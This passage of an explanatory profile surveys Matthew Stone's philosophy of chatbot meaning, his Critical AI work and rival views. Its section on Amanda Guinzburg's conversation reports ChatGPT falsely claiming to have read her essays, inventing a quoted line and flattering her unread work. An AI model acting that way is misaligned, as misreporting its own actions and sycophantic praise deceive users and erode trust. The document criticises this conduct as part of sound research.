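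But slips don't prove everything Stone and Stojnić want. The contestant did intend to speak English and to answer a question. A defender of intentions can accept that speakers don't need a separate intention for each word and still insist on some intention behind the whole utterance. To show that words can have meaning when nothing is intended, Stone and Stojnić need their positive account, which requires conventional words and constructions, the right causal history, and a coherent conversation. The coherence requirement draws on *Inquiry and Logical Form* (2025), where Stojnić and Stone argue that conventions also organise how people pursue questions together.

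### How a language model tells two rackets apart

A model's only input is text, so it must distinguish the two meanings of "racket" by the words around them. It represents each occurrence of a word as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction, because that helps the model predict sporting words, and the numbers for those near "din" and "banging" in another. Eventually the two kinds of occurrence form separate clusters. Stone and Stojnić compare the activation of one of these patterns with a person's selection of a word.

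Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that this is possible because "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. A model does start with the same numbers, but as it processes a sentence it revises them using the surrounding words, and the revised numbers differ. Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument on this point, although the two studies they cite examined BERT, an early language model that is not a chatbot.

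Pronouns leave a larger gap in the argument. If a chatbot writes "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", something has to determine whether the relation between the clauses is Result or Parallel. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that models select word senses, and they point out that chatbot conversations are often coherent, but they give no comparable evidence that anything inside a model selects a coherence relation. If the surrounding text doesn't determine the relation either, the sentence may have no definite reading.

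### What the rivals say

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) keep the second and third claims and give up the first. They argue, in a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, that if one side of a conversation has no meaning, "the comprehension of the implicit meaning is an illusion". They add that people can hardly help reading intention into fluent text. Stone and Stojnić reply that this view would make the meaning of human slips an illusion too, and that critics would have to resort to roundabout descriptions of text that readers are "predisposed to interpret" as false.

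Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a decent answer to the second complaint. They compare chatbot text to an ant's trail that happens to spell an English sentence. A reader can pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text, which gives it what they call ersatz meaning. If a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because that reading is relevant and informative. A critic can likewise call an answer false on its most natural reading. This is a little clumsy, but the critic can still make the point, so the needs of critics alone don't establish the first claim.

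Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the third claim. They argue that anyone can observe that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. Answering, on their view, is an action, actions come with intentions, and answering reliably takes knowledge and therefore belief. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They think we can recognise this without inspecting its workings, just as people recognise each other's minds without inspecting brains. The argument depends most on its first step, because a sceptic will say that ChatGPT only appears to answer. Stone and Stojnić ask instead what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be, given what engineers know about it. Cappelen and Dever give them no specific answer.

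Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, are more cautious. They imagine Luke, who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one false sentence, which credits him with a proof by Gödel. When Luke repeats it, he still says something false about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. A model trained on the same sentence may be in Luke's position. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that it might need a lightweight intention to use words as the community does, and leave open whether it could have one. They also cite a 2006 paper by David DeVault, Iris Oved and Stone, which argued that this kind of reasoning did not yet secure reference for language programs but could in principle.

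Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that most chatbot text has derivative meaning, as a photocopy does. A model can write a new sentence and still inherit meaning from its training text, if it is sensitive to what makes text intelligible. New names are harder to explain this way. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to describe a historical figure under an invented name, it produced "Marion Starlight", who is recognisably Robespierre, though no one had used that name for him before. The simplest explanation might be that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre, and on some theories of mind, a good explanation of that sort is evidence that the intention exists.

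Stone and Stojnić answer with the example of a human player who gives the same description while thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary, and misremembering the facts. They say that the text is still about Robespierre, but one could equally say that the player made false statements about Barras. Stone and Stojnić also present Lederman and Mahowald as concluding that the name could refer only if GPT-4 had the intention, but Lederman and Mahowald claim only that such cases provide some evidence of intentions.

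### Is it enough to act in accord with a convention?

On Lewis's account, people take part in a convention by intentionally coordinating with one another. Stone and Stojnić don't think chatbots do this. They say it is enough that designers have built chatbots to act in accord with the conventions. They compare chatbots to a chess program, which doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess, even though its opponent is entitled to treat its output as moves.

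The analogy works up to a point, but the opponent is playing chess, and somebody connected the program's output to a board. Fitting the rules would not be enough on its own. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 fits the rule for "and", but also fits a pair of switches that have nothing to do with language. Causal history therefore matters a great deal to Stone and Stojnić, because it excludes the ants and connects a chatbot's "and" to the English word.

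Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had produced the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on those texts would be identical to one trained on English. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning. Stone and Stojnić can accept that the two models would be internally identical and still hold that their words differ in meaning because their histories differ. Putnam made the same argument about people on two planets who both say "water" but whose lakes hold different liquids.

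Grindrod (2024) independently supports Stone and Stojnić's view in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. He argues that language, unlike thought, can draw on an existing system, so a model's words may be meaningful even if it has no meaningful thoughts. This suggests that a newcomer to an established language can speak meaningfully just by acting in accord with it. It doesn't show that language could have existed if nobody had ever intended anything, and the histories that Stone and Stojnić rely on all lead back to people. Their position is therefore closer to Lederman and Mahowald's derivative meaning than they acknowledge.

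### Do newer systems have intentions?

Stone and Stojnić base their case for the third claim on the basic workings of chatbots. In a footnote, they consider more capable systems that retrieve documents, carry out programmed steps as agents, or write out their reasoning before they answer. They think these additions make intentions harder to attribute, because the additions obscure how the system chooses. The extra text may constrain the output, but the same reward model still guides the choice.

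The footnote's conclusion is hasty, because difficulty in understanding a system is a reason to be unsure about its intentions, not evidence that it has none. The appeal to the reward model is also weaker than it looks, since a simple training goal can produce a complicated system. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people intend many other things. The paper's own test for an intention was commitment, a decision that rules out later options. An agent that writes a plan and keeps to it, rejecting steps that don't fit, does at least something like this. To meet Grice's standard, it would also have to aim to change the user's mind through the user's recognition of that aim.

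Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim, so on their view the sentence about Madrid is meaningful even if they are wrong about whether Claude has intentions. Whether it has them matters more for a question they set aside, whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Stone once hoped that his own programs would mean what they said.

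## What does he criticise about chatbots, and what does he do in Critical AI?

Stone thinks people who want to criticise chatbots should take what chatbots write at face value. If ChatGPT writes that it has read an essay, the sentence is about reading, and it is false if ChatGPT never had the text. In the part of their 2026 paper that criticises chatbots, Stone and Stojnić apply this approach to a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg had with ChatGPT and published as screenshots in June 2025.

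### The essays ChatGPT had not read

Guinzburg wanted help choosing which of her essays to include in a letter to a literary agent. ChatGPT invited her to send them, and she asked how it would know which were best. "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would," it replied. She sent a link to the first essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece", though it had not retrieved the text.

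Guinzburg later noticed that ChatGPT's comments on one essay had left out Madonna and Instagram, and asked whether it was really reading. ChatGPT answered that it was reading every word, and praised a line about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown", which Guinzburg hadn't written. It then apologised and said that it could usually read posts on the website Medium but that another site, Substack, was more restricted. This was also misleading, because it hadn't read the Medium articles either.

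The claim to read like an editor encourages the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a talking program with doing much more than it does. The effect is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s as a caricature of a psychotherapist. It turned users' sentences into follow-up questions by simple pattern matching, and users felt they were talking to someone sympathetic.

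The praise is an example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please or agree with its user even when this makes it less accurate. "Stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own judgment, which requires having encountered the thing being judged. A guest who calls the soup delicious before tasting it misleads the cook, even if the soup is good. Stone and Stojnić cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that many chatbots gave warmer feedback on work the user cared about and often abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. The likely cause is training on human ratings, since raters often prefer a convincing reply that supports their mistake to one that corrects it.

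Researchers call an invented line like this a hallucination. A chatbot produces text that is likely given its training, and a neat remark about Instagram is likely whether or not Guinzburg wrote it. Similar inventions have damaged court cases, and in 2025 fake citations turned up in a White House health report.

Stone and Stojnić chose this conversation because it was spectacular, and they describe its faults as typical of chatbots in early 2025. The conversation shows that these faults can occur together when someone makes an ordinary request for help, but not how often they occurred then, let alone in chatbots of late 2026.

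They also say that a critic of an existing system doesn't need to care how it produces its sentences. They imagine the same conversation coming from a crowd of hidden human workers, from a simple program that stitches together found passages, and from ChatGPT. They think the same criticism applies each time because the user has the same experience. This is true of the invented quotation, which is wrong whoever produces it. But "I am actually reading them" would be true if hidden workers were reading the essays, so a critic does have to know something about how a chatbot works to know that its claims about itself are false.

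### Praise that happens to be true

AI researchers tend to treat honesty as fact-checkers do, testing claims that evidence could settle and leaving opinions alone. By that standard, ChatGPT does nothing wrong when it tells Guinzburg that her essay is stunning. Stone and Stojnić would not accept the praise as true, because they don't believe that ChatGPT makes aesthetic judgments, but they don't want their criticism to depend only on that. They argue that even if a later ChatGPT did read like an editor and really was stunned, over-the-top flattery would still be wrong, because it leads people to overrate the tool and use it compulsively.

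They call such flattery a deceptive pattern, a design choice that steers users into behaviour that serves the product rather than them. Another of their examples is the feedback on social media posts. Even an accurate count of the likes under a photograph can lead people to post for likes instead of for their friends.

In a less obvious case from Guinzburg's screenshots, ChatGPT told her that her selection was already "a fantastic spread" and offered to write a paragraph of the letter, although she had not asked for help with writing. Stone and Stojnić see this as an invitation to keep talking, and compare it to slot machines that their makers tuned by experiment to be addictive.

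The likes support the point better than the imaginary editor does. "Flattery" already means praise beyond what the work deserves, so flattery unsurprisingly stays objectionable. A real editor who is stunned by an essay may say so, and the writer learns something if a worse essay would have got less praise. The offer to write a paragraph is harder to judge, because a good assistant might make it too.

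Their account of the cause also has a gap. Stone and Stojnić say that ChatGPT "seems to be designed" to keep people on the site, but the training they describe rewards replies that paid raters like, and raters might simply like offers of help. One would want to know what the company measured before concluding that it tuned its chatbot for compulsive use.

*Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2025), a guide for teachers from Critical AI @ Rutgers, contains some evidence about incentives. In September 2025 OpenAI launched a way to buy products within ChatGPT, and Meta planned to use chatbot conversations to personalise advertisements. Both companies therefore have a reason to want longer conversations. The guide also cites Cheng and colleagues (2025), who suggest that people are drawn to models that validate them even though this may erode their judgment. If so, a company could end up with a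 flattering chatbot just by giving users what they choose.

Chatbot developers would not defend what happened to Guinzburg. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who developed the training method at OpenAI, wrote that they wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and counted fabrication as a failure of honesty. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too flattering, and said the company had relied too much on short-term user feedback. On this view, sycophancy is a defect that better training can reduce.

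Defenders of chatbots can also point to satisfied users. The columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5, a 2025 model, to find a children's camp for two dates when his usual camps were closed. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. Stone and Stojnić quote this story themselves as an example of a chatbot's words referring to real things and saying something true about them.

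Neither reply answers the objection about accurate praise and unrequested offers, since a completely reliable chatbot could still take up too much of a user's life. Weizenbaum had a similar worry. He followed the philosopher Hannah Arendt in thinking that political life depends on people giving reasons to one another as free equals, and he doubted that AI could ever contribute to that. Stone and Stojnić hope that criticism based on what chatbots' words mean can help theorists escape his pessimism, though they don't describe a better chatbot.

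### Whose values?

Ouyang and colleagues described their goal as a model "aligned with human values". The 2026 paper criticises this in a footnote, saying "They should read Arrow" and that perhaps they are counting on others not having read him. According to the footnote, the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in the early 1950s, shows that group decisions promoting "shared values" can be inclusive and fair only if a dictator makes them.

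The theorem is about rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule must work whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- If everyone ranks x above y, the group must too.
- The group's order of x and y must depend only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where they put some third option.
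- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference between two options automatically becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule that always yields a consistent ranking can satisfy all four. Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three people rank the ways a chatbot might respond to a weak essay:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | blunt | tactful | flattering |
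| Ben | tactful | flattering | blunt |
| Cal | flattering | blunt | tactful |

Ann and Cal prefer blunt to tactful. Ann and Ben prefer tactful to flattering. Ben and Cal prefer flattering to blunt. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so the group has no ranking.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks a neutral procedure could determine what humanity wants from a chatbot. But the footnote's claim is too strong. If people share the same values, they all rank the options alike and the group's ranking is obvious. The theorem causes trouble only for some patterns of disagreement. Cal's ranking is unusual, with flattery first, bluntness second and tact last. If Cal preferred tact to bluntness, as most people who love flattery probably would, the majorities would produce the consistent order tactful, flattering, blunt.

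A developer can also give up one of the conditions. Awarding points for each place in a ranking always gives a result and needs no dictator, but then a third option can affect the order of the other two. Developers could instead ask how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out, but there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Developers can therefore combine people's preferences without a dictator, but they have to decide whose preferences to count and which condition to drop. Calling the result "human values" hides those decisions.

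### From transcription to chatbots

In *The Origins of Generative AI in Transcription and Machine Translation* (2024), Stone, Goodlad and Sammons trace today's chatbots to programs that engineers built as "probabilistic scorers", a phrase Critical AI @ Rutgers quotes in its guide.

A transcription program shows what a scorer was for. The sounds of "I want a racket" are almost the same as those of "I want to rack it", which somebody might say at a pool table. A traditional program chooses the words W that give the highest value of

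P(sound | W) × P(W)

The first term measures how well the words fit the recording. The second comes from a language model and measures how likely those words are in English. If both sentences fit the recording equally well and the language model makes the first ten times as likely, the program writes "I want a racket". Early statistical translation worked in much the same way, with a sentence in another language, such as French, in place of the recording.

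Early methods for representing words as numbers could capture similarities between individual words. The transformer, the design behind current language models, works on whole sequences. Stone, Goodlad and Sammons say it offers "statistical proxies" for syntax. A system that can score possible next words can also write, by choosing a likely one, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) also traces the transformer's origin to translation. In a 2015 translation system, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced a way for a model to learn which parts of the source sentence to focus on, and the transformer followed from the same line of work. The paper uses this history to argue that generative AI rests on the labour of human translators.

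The history helps to explain hallucination. A transcript can be faithful to a recording and a translation to its original, but a chatbot's output generally has no such source. Guinzburg's link might have supplied one, but ChatGPT answered without using it.

A technology's origins don't determine what it can do later, however. OpenAI tested its first GPT model in 2018 on tasks such as answering questions, and developers have since trained models on human ratings and given them tools for searching the web. Sam Bowman, a researcher who has worked at Anthropic, argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that these models often seem to form internal representations of the outside world. The article appeared in the journal *Critical AI*, which also published Stone's history.

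Stone, Goodlad and Sammons make a stronger case when they use the history to criticise how companies present chatbots. Engineers in the days of Apple's assistant Siri knew that a machine's "reasoning" and "learning from experience" were computational stand-ins for human abilities. "Learning from experience", for example, meant adjusting statistics to new data. But the engineers rarely explained this, so when such systems reached the public, people heard the terms without the qualification.

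The guide also cites the 2024 article for the charge that OpenAI abandoned decades of good practice by releasing its models as chatbots that call themselves "I". A scorer doesn't have to talk about itself, so somebody chose to make it do so. The rule already had exceptions, though. Siri said "I", and so did Gilbert and George, the bank teller and customer that Stone helped to animate in 1994. Gilbert and George were talking to each other, which may be the important difference. Stone still thinks the ELIZA effect is appropriate in interactive stories and similar work, where a creative team uses fairly simple processing to make an experience absorbing.

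### His place in Critical AI

The 2024 history came out of Critical AI, an initiative that formed in 2018 under Goodlad's leadership, according to Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences' *Scholarly Leadership*. Goodlad explained there that "critical" need not mean negative or even sceptical. Critical AI @ Rutgers now says that its steering committee leads the initiative. Stone helps run it as one of fifteen ordinary members of the committee, which Goodlad chairs.

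Stone is one of 29 associate editors of *Critical AI*, a Duke University Press journal, and is responsible for natural language processing. Goodlad is its cofounder and editor in chief. The two also edited issue 2.1, on large language models, together. The issue also covers subjects other than chatbots. Rutgers University previewed it with "Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice", an essay by Maurice Wallace and Matthew Peeler, which begins with a genealogy website that makes the faces in old photographs blink and smile.

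Emily Bender is also an associate editor, so her disagreement with Stone over chatbot meaning evidently doesn't stop them from working on the same journal. The teachers' guide takes up Bender's phrase "stochastic parrots" and says that language models do not understand language as people do, a claim Stone could accept.

The guide's complaints go well beyond those in the 2026 paper and include copyright, bias, surveillance, environmental damage and the poor conditions of people who label data. Goodlad and Sharon Stoerger drafted the first version in 2023 and many others have added to it, so it is not a reliable record of Stone's own views. However, he and Goodlad survey a broad range of harms in *Beyond Chatbot-K* (2024).

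Goodlad's own essays are more concerned with corporate power and literary history. *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language* objects to a giant corporation's attempt to turn Goodlad into "a generative AI user", and recalls Winston Smith's fear as he begins a diary in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an interview for University of California Press' *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (2026), Goodlad argues that scholarship on the nineteenth century gives a useful view of the AI boom.

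Stone also takes part in the initiative's public events. In October 2023 he joined a panel on what critical AI literacy is and why people need it, which opened an online symposium for teachers, writers and other citizens. In May 2025, according to the events list of Critical AI @ Rutgers, he and Goodlad joined the anthropologist Webb Keane to discuss how anthropology and comparative literature might help measure machine intelligence.

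### Languages and communities

According to a reporter for Rutgers University, Stone said at a 2023 symposium that language programs tend to rely on text scraped from the internet, which is available in only a handful of languages, such as English, Chinese or Spanish. Taken literally, that is too strong, because many other languages have some text online. But people who speak a language with little online text can expect programs to work less well.

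The same article describes Stone's work with Vukosi Marivate, a Rutgers graduate who chairs data science at the University of Pretoria. Marivate wants Africans, who speak about 2,000 native languages, to build language technology themselves instead of waiting for governments or foreign companies. Stone and other Rutgers faculty worked with Marivate on a two-week institute in Pretoria in the summer of 2024. It covered design justice, an approach in which the communities affected by a technology lead its design. For two days, the public could help translate, collect local language data and train new models.

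Stone has a similar project in New Jersey. Rutgers University announced the $44,900 award in *CS Professor Matthew Stone Awarded Funding for Community-led Language Technology for NJ*. It funds work on how grassroots organisations in the state could use speech recognition, machine translation and question answering. His collaborators are Goodlad and Chloe Kitzinger from Critical AI and Carlos Decena from the university's Institute for the Study of Global Racial Justice. The project is mostly a workshop where computer scientists and community members look for research questions, so working software would have to come later. By Stone's account, generative AI descends from two of these three technologies. Someone who needs a tenancy letter translated also has the original to check the translation against.

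Rutgers University's *ReDDDoT Phase 1* describes a larger grant, $300,000 from the National Science Foundation, for planning AI tools for university writing from October 2024 to January 2027. The project team asks students and instructors what they want to learn and what existing tools do well or badly, then brings the answers to AI researchers in "design labs". The project fits Stone's interests closely, but the description doesn't name the investigators, so his part in it is uncertain.

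Funding for this sort of work has been insecure. MLA (2023), the professional association for scholars of language and literature, listed a National Endowment for the Humanities grant to Goodlad for Design Justice Labs, an online collection of research and teaching materials. In April 2025, DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, cancelled a grant to Goodlad from the same agency, according to *Lauren Goodlad*, a profile from UCHRI, a humanities institute in California.
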